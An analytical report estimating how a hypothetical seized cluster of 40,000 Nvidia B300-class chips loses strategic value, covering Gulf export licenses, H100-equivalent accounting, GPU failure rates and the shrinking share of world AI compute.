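# How a Seized AI Cluster Loses Strategic Value as New Chip Generations Ship

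## What a frozen stock of AI chips is and how its value is measured

AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic behind modern artificial intelligence. The US company Nvidia is their largest supplier. Data center operators install them by the tens of thousands, and a group of chips that can work together on one site is called a cluster. Most operators buy each new generation as it ships. A frozen stock is a set of AI chips that its holder can neither add to nor replace with newer generations. A state would hold a frozen stock if it seized a foreign company's data center and the country controlling chip exports then cut off supply.

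A chip can keep working for years after it stops giving its holder any advantage. In November 2025 Nvidia's management told investors that customers were fully using its older Hopper and Ampere chips as well as the newest ones, according to the transcript in AllMind's *Q3 2026 NVIDIA Corp Earnings Call*. Nvidia has an interest in telling buyers that its products last, but the claim is plausible when demand exceeds supply. An Ampere chip, a design from 2020, does about an eighth as much arithmetic as the best Nvidia chip on sale at the time of that call. Its owner can rent it out or run a chatbot on it, but will not overtake a competitor who has the newer chip. A measure of the chips' strategic value therefore has to track how fast the holder's advantage shrinks while the machines keep running.

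### How foreign-operated clusters come to stand in a host state

Companies build AI data centers abroad largely for electricity. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), attributes the Gulf's appeal to cheap energy and accommodating regulation there, and to permitting limits and grid bottlenecks in the United States. Gulf governments have also proposed "digital embassies", which would keep a foreign firm's data under the law of the firm's home country, although the servers would still be on the host's territory.

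Exporting the chips there requires US government approval. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department approved exports to G42 and Humain. Business Recorder's *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) describes G42 as a state-run AI company in Abu Dhabi and Humain as an AI venture backed by the Saudi government. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* limits the exports to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's newest product, on condition that the companies meet security and reporting requirements. The statement does not explicitly say that the limit applies to each company separately, but Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported that it does.

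The product name is also ambiguous, because "GB300" can mean a module with two processors. The power figures suggest that the approvals count single processors. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) equates the approvals with a 100-megawatt data center in each country. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, 35,000 processors draw 49 megawatts. A whole data center draws roughly twice as much as its chips, according to a rule of thumb in *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. That brings the total to about 98 megawatts.

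Both approvals were for far fewer chips than the companies wanted. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years. Deliveries were also slow. Just Security reports that Humain received at least some chips in December 2025 and that only a "first batch" had reached G42 by July 2026.

That month the United States eased the rules for the UAE. Just Security describes the result as near-unfettered access for the Emirati government and G42. The text of the rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), is narrower. From July 10, 2026, it lets three groups receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a license:

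- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors;
- G42 and its affiliate Core42, whose access lapses on April 6, 2027, unless the US government acts before then;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Everyone else still needs a license or a place on the list. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, likewise calls the rule an entity-specific framework. The rule leaves Saudi Arabia's position unchanged.

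The American companies on that list matter most for a seizure, because a data center that Microsoft or Oracle runs in the UAE is a foreign-operated cluster within the host government's physical reach. G42, an Emirati company, already holds its own chips, which would become a frozen stock without any seizure if Washington stopped further exports. Export-control law exempts rules like the July one from public comment and waiting periods, so a rule withdrawing access could presumably take effect just as quickly. Nothing in the licenses or the July rule suggests that either Gulf government plans to take a foreign cluster. The Gulf is a useful example because the quantities and terms are public.

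### What the chips do

To train a model, chips process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers, called parameters or "weights", until the model's predictions improve. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses, and a chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models at a given date and the training runs that produce them.

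Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Language models read and write in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word, so tokens per day is a natural unit of production. Inference is easier to divide among chips than training because separate groups of chips can serve separate users, and slower chips can still produce tokens at a lower rate.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a specific purpose, such as working better in a particular language or handling a ministry's paperwork. It takes a small fraction of the compute used in the original training.

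An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, so the holder of a frozen stock does not need to train a model from scratch. Developers of closed models keep their weights private, and a state that had just seized a cluster could hardly expect their cooperation.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

Comparing a frozen stock with a changing world requires a common unit. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, or H100e, named after the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. For any collection of chips,

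H100e = Σ (number of chips of a type × peak speed of that type) ÷ peak speed of one H100

where speed means dense 8-bit operations per second. "8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers, and "dense" excludes a shortcut that lets a chip skip some of the zeros. An H100 reaches about 2 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second. An A100, the main Ampere chip, comes to about 0.32 H100e, and a B200 or B300, from the Blackwell generation, to about 2.5. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts the dense 8-bit speed of the newer Rubin chip at roughly 3.5 times that of Blackwell's GB200 version, which makes a Rubin chip worth about 8.8 H100e.

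Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic because the major labs now use it widely for both training and inference. The choice seldom changes how chips rank, since halving the precision usually doubles the speed of every chip. But the H100e figure comes from specification sheets and leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, which often limits inference more than arithmetic does. It also leaves out the connections between chips, the software, and the electricity each operation uses. For example, the B200 and B300 score about the same in H100e, though the B300 has 50% more memory and is faster at 4-bit arithmetic.

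In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. Newer chips are evidently improving at this work faster than their H100e ratings are rising. Measuring a frozen stock in H100e will therefore overstate its ability to run models, but will be more accurate for raw arithmetic.

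### Nvidia's generations

Nvidia now aims for a new product every year. The table shows both when it presented each generation and when customers began to receive it in quantity.

| Generation and main chip | Presented | Volume shipments | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100) | May 2020 | mid-2020 | 0.32 |
| Hopper (H100) | March 2022 | from about October 2022 | 1 |
| Blackwell (B200) | March 2024 | from late 2024 | about 2.5 |
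| Blackwell Ultra (B300) | March 2025 | from mid-2025 | about 2.5 |
| Rubin | March 2025 | from August 2026 | about 8.8 |
| Rubin Ultra | March 2025 | planned for 2027 | not yet comparable |
| Feynman | March 2025, name only | planned for 2028 | not yet comparable |

Only shipment dates affect a frozen stock, because nobody can use a new chip before it ships. Hopper took about seven months from presentation to shipment, and Rubin about seventeen. Even after a new generation ships, the old one stays on the market. Nvidia kept selling Hopper chips through late 2025, about a year after Blackwell arrived, and Epoch AI notes that Hopper sales rose in the quarter after Blackwell had reached about 70 percent.

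Rubin has moved faster. Nvidia sells it with its Vera processor in racks of 72 chips called Vera Rubin. The first revenue-generating racks shipped in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*, and Nvidia expected them to supply about a fifth of its data center revenue in the quarter from August to October. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported that they brought in $20 billion, out of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia announced. The largest cloud companies needed about a month to bring the racks into production, half the time the first Blackwell racks took, according to Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*.

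The dates after Rubin are less certain. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber, the rack meant for Rubin Ultra, had slipped to 2028 because of trouble with a circuit board. *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* (The Next Web) explains that Kyber is a rack-scale system of 144 chips, linked so fast that they work on one model almost as a single machine. *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia denied the delay, and in November the company still gave 2027 for Rubin Ultra and 2028 for Feynman. Both accounts could be partly right, because the chip could ship on time in the existing, smaller rack. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) says this would leave Nvidia with no proven way to scale the chip past its current design. If Kyber is late, a frozen stock would fall behind somewhat more slowly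 at running the largest models.

### The reference cluster and three measures of value

The reference cluster is a hypothetical installation of 40,000 B300-class chips, slightly more than one of the Gulf licenses allowed, which the host state seizes intact at the end of 2025. At 2.5 H100e per chip, it amounts to 100,000 H100e. Its peak speed is about 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, and by the same arithmetic as before it needs a little over 110 megawatts. When seized, it contains the best chips that Nvidia ships in volume. Eight months later Rubin arrives, and about 11,400 Rubin chips, in some 160 racks, match the cluster's peak speed.

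The scenario assumes that new chips stop arriving immediately, with no smuggling to make up the loss, and that the holder can keep the cluster running, which takes power, cooling, technicians and working software. Either assumption could fail in practice. In July 2026, Just Security described Iranian strikes on data centers in Bahrain and the UAE, where Amazon's servers had been offline since early March. The scenario sets such dangers aside to isolate the effect of newer chips elsewhere. The only physical loss it includes is attrition, the fraction of chips that fail permanently each year and are not replaced.

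The value of what is left depends on what the holder wants from it, and three measures cover most purposes.

The cluster's share of world compute is its H100e divided by the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts that total at more than 15 million H100e in early 2026, which makes the reference cluster's share just under 0.7 percent. The total is a rough estimate, since Epoch AI counts delivered chips that are still waiting for installation and does not subtract retired ones. It gives most of its estimates a margin of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

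The ability to complete a given task is closer to a yes-or-no matter: can the cluster finish a particular job in an acceptable time? For a training run,

time = total FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × fraction of the peak achieved)

If the reference cluster sustains a third of its peak throughput, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about two and a half weeks. The same run would take about as long in 2030 as in 2026, apart from any slowdown due to attrition, but developers keep making frontier runs larger.

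Absolute output is what the cluster produces, for instance in tokens per day, with no reference to anyone else.

These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose that over one year the world's compute doubles, 5 percent of the cluster's chips fail, and better software and more efficient models let each surviving chip produce twice as many tokens of the same quality. The cluster's share of world compute falls by slightly more than half, but its output rises by 90 percent. The run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 5 percent longer, while a frontier run that has doubled in size takes 2.1 times as long. If chip production instead stopped everywhere, all fleets would wear out together, and the cluster could keep its share even as its output fell.

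A tax office that uses a cluster to read documents and draft letters cares about output, which can rise each year even as the cluster falls in the world rankings. A government that wants to train its own frontier model needs the cluster to pass a threshold that keeps rising. When the aim is to out-compute a rival, for example in cyber operations, more tokens per day help little if the rival's supply has grown faster.

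## How many of the chips keep working each year

A frozen stock of chips physically shrinks when a chip fails and nobody can return it to service. Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and a typical server holds eight. Each GPU has one or two large processor dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), on a board with power regulators and connectors to the rest of the server. These parts fail in different ways, and many failures are temporary.

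### What breaks and what a restart cures

Cosmic rays and thermal noise flip bits even in healthy memory, and the GPU corrects single flipped bits automatically. When defects or wear cause errors it cannot correct, it replaces the faulty row of memory cells with a spare. According to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which analyzes a South Korean cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s, a GPU needs replacing once eight such errors have used up spare rows in the same memory bank.

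The processor can stop working or, more rarely, return wrong numbers without any error message. Other components on the board can fail while the processor still works. Joints and connectors expand and contract as the chip heats and cools, and eventually a contact may break, so that the server no longer detects the GPU. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) lists such contact failures and loose connections as common causes of this problem, known as a GPU "falling off the bus".

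Many faults that look fatal can be fixed with a restart or reset. In Lablup's classification of error codes by remedy, restarting the program is enough after a contained memory error, resetting the GPU clears a fault in the links between GPUs, and rebooting the server can bring back a GPU that has lost its connection to the server. In one incident that Cui and colleagues describe, a small management processor on a GPU hung and the server was out of use for 23 hours, but a reboot fixed the problem.

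*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) distinguishes transient faults from permanent ones, which need repair or replacement by a vendor. The holder of a seized cluster has no vendor, so it also loses the chips that an ordinary operator would have repaired or replaced.

### From a log of interruptions to an annual rate

The most familiar failure figure comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 language model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' HBM. If each of those 220 interruptions had destroyed a different chip, the annual rate would be

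(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9 percent.

The paper's numbers are slightly inconsistent. Its percentage for faulty GPUs fits 126 cases better than 148, and using 126 would lower the result to about 8 percent.

The larger problem is that Meta did not publish how many GPUs it replaced. A training run of this kind stops when any one GPU stops, so a chip that recovers after a reset counts the same in the log as a dead one. A single bad chip can also appear in the log several times. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times, but that does not prove the chips recovered, because automation can also move a job onto spare servers.

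A newer Meta log, published in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), shows 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a job using about 32,000 GPUs. The equivalent rate calculated from the Llama 3 log is 3.8. In the newer log, memory had become the largest cause, at 23 percent of interruptions, while faulty GPU compute had fallen to 7 percent. Assuming eight GPUs per server, the same calculation now gives about 3 percent a year.

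Some of this improvement would not carry over to a seized cluster. Salpekar and colleagues credit fixes for particular faults, but also "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs", and the holder of a seized cluster could not replace the chips it isolated. Counts of interruptions can also overstate how many servers are faulty, because the same server can fail repeatedly. In their log, 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent data corruption came from only seven servers.

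Published failure rates for older chips are even less usable. Kokolis and colleagues followed two Meta clusters with a total of 24,000 A100s for 11 months and counted 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days on one and 2.3 on the other. Counting every failure on the first cluster as a dead GPU would imply that 30 percent of the chips died each year, which is far too high because many of the failures were in the network or the file system. The rate on that cluster also varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 within a year, partly because of a driver bug that Meta later fixed. Meta swapped GPUs about three times as often on the first cluster as on the second, possibly because its workloads were harder on them, so a holder might slow attrition somewhat by running the chips less hard.

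The highest published failure rates are IBM's, at 2 to 5 percent a month, cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures during inference. Many of these failures needed vendor repair. Without any repairs, the losses would compound to between 22 and 46 percent a year. The citation does not separate GPUs from other hardware or give the proportion that returned to service, so the rates cannot be used to estimate attrition. The need for vendor repair does suggest that losing access to the vendor could matter a good deal.

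### Counting the chips that were lost

Counts of replaced chips would be better evidence, but operators rarely publish them. Cui and colleagues come close to providing such a count in their 855-day study of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its 848 Ampere GPUs logged 63,253 errors, an average of about 75 per chip, but one GPU produced 99 percent of the errors in the largest category. Serious double-bit memory errors affected only six GPUs. The operators probably replaced those six, which would be a replacement rate of 0.3 percent a year.

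The true figure must be higher, because GPUs also fail for other reasons. If each of Delta's 31 "off the bus" errors had destroyed a different GPU, the total would still be just under 2 percent. But Delta's Ampere chips were in use only about half the time, and a cluster running day and night would probably lose more.

There is little evidence on failure rates for Blackwell, the generation in the reference cluster. Lablup recorded 13 GPU hardware failures among its 504 B200s in 55 days. A simple extrapolation gives 17 percent a year. Ten of the failures left an error code that identified the server, and those ten occurred on seven servers, one of which failed three times. Lablup describes only one GPU replacement. The replaced GPU had used 254 spare memory rows before its server stopped recognizing it.

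One replacement in 55 days works out to 1.3 percent a year, but with only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from nearly zero to about 7 percent. The cluster also had servers that were impaired but had not failed. Three of its 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was left out of a large training job, mostly because operators suspected them of slowing the job down. Such servers could still run inference.

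### Ageing and common defects

These logs mostly cover chips in their first few years. The best long record is from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran 18,688 Nvidia GPUs from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues) reports that the machine at first failed about once a week, less often than its operators had expected. Failures began to rise in mid-2015. At the peak, Titan lost an average of 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU, equivalent to 23 percent of the machine a year.

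A manufacturing defect on the card caused the failures, while the GPU chip itself was sound. Heat made the problem worse, and GPUs high in a rack failed sooner than those lower down. Although Nvidia no longer made the part, Oak Ridge obtained 9,500 replacements, some from existing stocks and some perhaps newly made, and the failure rate fell. A state under an export ban could not count on getting replacements.

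In *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, Min, Hong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 19,319 GPUs installed in the Titan supercomputer before 2016. Of these, 4,220 failed, many after about three and a half years. Few of the GPUs installed later failed. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* reports more than 100,000 GPU-years of total service, so the average loss was about 4 percent a year. It would have been higher without the preventive replacements. The failure rate can also change over time, so a cluster of identical chips bought together can have few failures for three years and then deteriorate quickly.

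### Do chips last three years or eight?

Some published lifetimes are much shorter than these rates imply. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, reported an unnamed Google architect's estimate of one to three years. He also derived the 9 percent annual rate from Meta's log and multiplied it by three to get about 27 percent over three years. Even if that rate is right, about three-quarters of the chips would still work after three years, the upper end of the architect's estimate. Goedecke, in a blog post, doubts that the architect knew how often Google's GPUs fail, because someone who knew the actual failure rate would probably have cited it.

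Other short lifespan estimates concern economics. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* suggests that a chip may stay competitive at the frontier for only one or two years, and argues that an old chip can become uneconomical when its output is worth less than the electricity it uses. A commercial operator with limited power would then replace it. A state that cannot buy newer chips may keep the old one running for as long as it works.

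Operators' own practice suggests that chips last longer. Google was still running seven- to eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, at full utilization, according to a note from the research firm Alpine Macro reported in *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025). Goedecke cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, who claimed in February 2026 that AWS had never retired an A100 server. The A100 was then almost six years old. The largest cloud companies also assume long lives in their accounts, though investors dispute the figures. In *Resetting GPU depreciation*, SiliconANGLE gives about six years as the current norm and expects it to fall to five.

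None of this shows that individual chips rarely fail. Google and AWS can repair their machines, so a server still in service may contain several replacement GPUs. An accounting life is a forecast of how long a server will be useful. Goedecke also relays an online comment that is only an anecdote but does address GPU losses directly. It describes an academic cluster that lost less than 20 percent of its GPUs in six years, or under 4 percent a year.

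### The reference cluster after five years

With a constant attrition rate *a*, the number of working chips after *t* years is 40,000 × (1 − *a*)^*t*. The table also shows how many servers would still have every GPU working after five years, assuming eight GPUs per server and failures spread at random.

| Annual attrition | Chips after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Complete servers after 5 years, no parts moved | Complete servers after 5 years, GPUs regrouped |
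|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 38,800 | 36,500 | 34,300 | 1,480 | 4,290 |
| 5% | 38,000 | 34,300 | 31,000 | 640 | 3,870 |
| 9% | 36,400 | 30,100 | 25,000 | 115 | 3,120 |

The last two columns show why the holder would strip damaged servers for parts. At 5 percent attrition, 77 percent of the chips still work after five years, but only 13 percent of the original 5,000 servers have all eight working. This hardly matters for inference that needs one or two GPUs at a time, but large training jobs usually need complete servers. Using working GPUs from some damaged servers to repair others would give the holder about 3,870 full servers and leave about 1,130 empty.

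The empty servers can also supply spare parts. A broken power supply or main board can idle eight healthy GPUs, and the Llama 3 log lists 21 interruptions from parts of this kind. By the earlier method, that is at most 7 percent of servers a year. If 2 percent of servers a year failed permanently in this way and there were no spare parts, the cluster would be down to about 28,000 usable chips after five years. Fewer than 500 servers would have needed parts over that time, so the empty machines could probably supply them and keep the total close to 31,000.

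Moving processors is harder in practice than the arithmetic implies. Where two processors share a module, as in some GB300 products, the holder may have to move them as a pair. Software licenses can also cause delays. Lablup describes servers that could not rejoin the cluster for hours after a hardware replacement because nobody had renewed their GPU licenses, and a seized cluster's licensor would have no reason to help.

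An annual loss rate of 5 percent seems reasonable as the central case for the reference cluster, with 3 percent as the low case and 9 percent as the high one. The direct evidence from maintained fleets leans toward the lower end, but a holder without vendor repair should lose chips faster, and nobody has yet observed B300s after many years of use. A shared defect could push losses outside this range. If the cluster lost 3 percent a year for three years and then lost chips at Titan's peak rate for two, about 21,600 would remain, fewer than in the 9 percent case. Without such a defect, at 5 percent a year, half the chips would still be working after thirteen years.

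## How fast the cluster's share of world compute shrinks

The reference cluster's share of world compute halves in about nine months, far faster than its chips wear out, because chip makers keep supplying everyone else. The speed of the decline depends almost entirely on how fast the world's stock of AI chips grows.

### The share formula and the share half-life

With annual attrition *a*, the cluster keeps (1 − *a*) of its compute after a year. If the world stock grows by a factor *g* over the same year, the cluster's share becomes

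share(1) = starting share × (1 − *a*) ÷ *g*

The same multiplication applies every year, so after *t* years

share(*t*) = starting share × ((1 − *a*) ÷ *g*)^*t*

If the cluster loses 5 percent of its compute to attrition each year while the world stock grows 2.5-fold, its share of world compute each year is 0.95 ÷ 2.5 = 38 percent of the previous year's share.

The share half-life is the time *T* in which the share falls by half. Setting ((1 − *a*) ÷ *g*)^*T* equal to ½ and taking logarithms gives

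*T* = ln 2 ÷ (ln *g* − ln(1 − *a*))

The cluster's share falls because of growth elsewhere, measured by ln *g*, and the cluster's own failures, measured by −ln(1 − *a*). The larger the sum of these two terms, the shorter the half-life. In the example, the terms are 0.916 and 0.051, so growth elsewhere causes about 95 percent of the decline, and the half-life is 0.72 years, or 8.6 months.

This formula does not include the starting share, so a state that seized ten times as many chips would lose share at the same rate. It would fall to any given share only about 2.4 years later than a state with the smaller cluster.

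### How Epoch AI estimates the world total

Chip companies seldom publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales mostly from revenue, and its *Methodology* explains the steps for each company. Nvidia reports quarterly revenue from AI processors and servers, which totaled $111 billion from February to October 2025. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models using what Nvidia's managers tell investors, then divides each model's share by an estimated price, such as $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200 in a rack system. It then multiplies the number of chips of each model by that model's H100e rating to get the compute sold.

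Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates how much of Broadcom's revenue comes from TPUs and derives their price from manufacturing costs and Broadcom's likely profit margin. For Huawei it combines outside analysts' estimates, and for Amazon it relies mainly on a figure the company released.

Company disclosures give some idea of the errors in Epoch AI's estimates. Nvidia's chief executive put shipments through October 2025, excluding China, at 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is about 15 percent too low for Blackwell, the more powerful generation. Epoch AI first estimated 2.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, but Amazon then announced 1.4 million. This error was large for Amazon but changed the world total by less than 4 percent.

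Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total AI compute sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100e. The reference cluster has 100,000 H100e, so it starts with 0.5 percent of that total. Epoch AI's earlier total of more than 15 million probably left out most of the last quarter of 2025, because the Nvidia and Google sales data it was using in January 2026 stopped around the start of November.

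Epoch AI's usual margin of error is a factor of 1.5, so with an estimate of 20 million, the true total could be between 13 and 30 million, and the cluster's share between 0.33 and 0.75 percent. The half-life would not change if the totals for later years were off by the same factor.

Many of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year it said weeks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that chip makers record a sale when the hardware reaches their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers for someone else. About 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025 if the lag between sale and operation was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two, so the cluster would start at 0.6 or 0.8 percent of operating chips. But the chips in transit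 start running within months, and a constant lag delays the decline in the cluster's share without slowing it.

Including retired chips in the total changes the cluster's share only slightly. Epoch AI reasons that sales have grown so quickly that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the total even if chips lasted forever. In its sales table, all the chips from 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e, or 8 percent of the total at the end of 2025. If their owners had scrapped all of them, the reference cluster's share would have been 0.54 percent instead of 0.5 percent.

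### Growth of the stock and growth of additions

Published growth rates for AI compute can refer to the stock, meaning everything sold so far, or to additions, meaning what makers sell in a given quarter or year. The share formula needs the growth of the stock, which is

growth of the stock = 1 + (additions during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year)

The table's figures for 2022 to 2024 are sums from Epoch AI's January 2026 sales data. The 2025 figures are based on its May 2026 estimates, which include some revisions.

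| Year | Sold during the year (million H100e) | Total sold by year's end (million H100e) | Growth of additions | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – | – |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.6× | 5.6× |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 4.1× | 4.4× |
| 2025 | about 14 | about 20 | 2.7× | about 3× |

The stock grew faster than additions in each of these years because there were few existing chips compared with new ones. The early rows are less reliable because Epoch AI has no figures for AMD, Amazon or Huawei before 2024, which makes growth in 2024 look somewhat higher than it was.

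A stock of 100,000 H100e frozen at the end of 2023 would have made up about 6 percent of all the compute sold by then. Its share would have fallen to about 1.5 percent a year later and 0.5 percent at the end of 2025.

Growth in AI computing capacity has slowed since 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In January 2026, Epoch AI had published a higher rate of 3.3 times a year, with a 90 percent interval from 2.7 to 4.1. It described this as growth in total available capacity but had fitted the rate to quarterly sales. The higher rate covers the period from 2022, so it includes the 2023 surge.

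If additions to the world's stock of compute grow at a steady rate, the stock's own growth gradually approaches that rate. Makers sold about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, nearly two-thirds of it from Nvidia, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. That equals one reference cluster every two days. If quarterly sales grow 2.5-fold a year from there, the stock reaches about 53 million H100e at the end of 2026, 135 million at the end of 2027 and 340 million at the end of 2028. Over those three years, the stock's growth slows from 2.65-fold a year to about 2.5-fold.

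Assuming that the stock grows 2.5 times a year therefore slightly understates how fast the cluster's share shrinks. The assumption is also close to the longer-term rate. Epoch AI found that the computing power of Nvidia's chips alone had grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019. At that rate, the share held by a stock that stopped growing would halve every ten months.

### The reference cluster's share through 2030

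The next table starts from a 0.5 percent share at the end of 2025 and assumes the world stock grows at a constant rate. It includes attrition of 5 percent a year except where marked.

| Growth of world stock per year | Share half-life | Share after 1 year | After 3 years, before attrition | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 18 months | 0.32% | 0.15% | 0.13% | 0.05% |
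| 2× | 11 months | 0.24% | 0.06% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 2.5× | 8.6 months | 0.19% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.004% |
| 3× | 7.2 months | 0.16% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.002% |

Attrition has little effect on how fast the cluster's share shrinks. Over three years, losing 5 percent of chips a year removes about a seventh (1 − 0.95³) of the share the cluster would otherwise have, while 2.5-fold annual growth in the world stock of compute removes 94 percent. At that growth rate, raising attrition from 3 to 9 percent a year, the plausible range, shortens the half-life of the cluster's share only from 8.8 to 8.2 months. Even if the cluster lost 23 percent of its chips every year, the worst rate on the Titan supercomputer, the half-life would be 7.1 months, about the same as with ordinary attrition and a world stock that triples each year.

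Heavy spending on repairs and spare parts can therefore preserve the cluster's output, but it does almost nothing to keep the cluster's share of world compute from shrinking. If the world stock grows 2.5 times a year, the holder would need about 1.5 million more H100e to still have 0.5 percent of it at the end of 2028. That is roughly 170,000 Rubin chips, more than four times the number of chips it seized.

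### The first year against 2026 data

Almost a year of the projection has now passed. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.6-fold growth in a year is close to the table's 2.5× row. At 2.6-fold growth, the cluster would end its first year with 0.18 percent of world compute, compared with 0.19 percent in the table.

That estimate also agrees with the sales trend. If the year in question ended in September 2026, the stock grew from about 16 million H100e to 42 million, the same total that sales growing 2.5 times a year would have produced. On that trend, chipmakers sold about 9 million H100e between July and September, or one reference cluster a day.

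The only published figure from which a 2026 world total can be calculated comes from *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), which reported Epoch AI's count of more than 60 very large sites in July. The article equates their combined capacity, about 12 million H100e, with 27 percent of the world's deployed compute. This implies a world total of 44 million H100e, about a third more than the sales trend implies for the middle of the year. However, the 12 million includes sites under construction. If the 27 percent refers only to the parts already running, the world total would be lower and could match the trend. If 44 million is right, the cluster's share had already fallen to 0.22 percent by July.

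Sales picked up as the year went on. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between its second and third fiscal quarters, to 2 million H100e, the equivalent of twenty reference clusters. Nvidia was between chip generations, and Epoch AI had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect Nvidia's gap between generations. With Rubin now shipping, growth for the whole of 2026 is more likely to be above 2.5 than below it.

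### Whether the growth can continue

Growth in additions to world compute is roughly growth in spending multiplied by growth in compute per dollar. The largest cloud companies have been raising capital spending by about 70 percent a year. According to Epoch AI's trend figures, AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives about 2.5, which matches the observed annual growth factor for additions. The world stock can therefore keep growing at this pace only if spending keeps rising steeply.

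That will be hard to finance. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. Two more years of 70 percent growth would bring it to nearly $3 trillion. The money has so far come mostly from profits, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the companies have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. A fall in AI stock prices would make selling shares less attractive and could make lenders more cautious, but it would slow the decline in the cluster's share only if companies then ordered fewer chips.

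Electricity also limits how fast the world stock can grow. The reference cluster uses about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, counting the whole data center. If chips became no more efficient, raising the world stock from 20 million H100e to 340 million would take about 360 gigawatts of additional power. Epoch AI estimates that AI worldwide was drawing only tens of gigawatts in mid-2026. Newer chips do more computation per watt, but they would have to do more than three times as much to keep the increase below 100 gigawatts.

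Local opposition could slow construction too. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a Gallup poll from March 2026 in which 71 percent of American adults opposed AI data centers in their area. The same page lists eight projects that residents or courts had contested, blocked or stopped, compared with 20 large sites under construction and 76 in operation. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so opposition in 2026 would mostly affect chips from 2028 onward.

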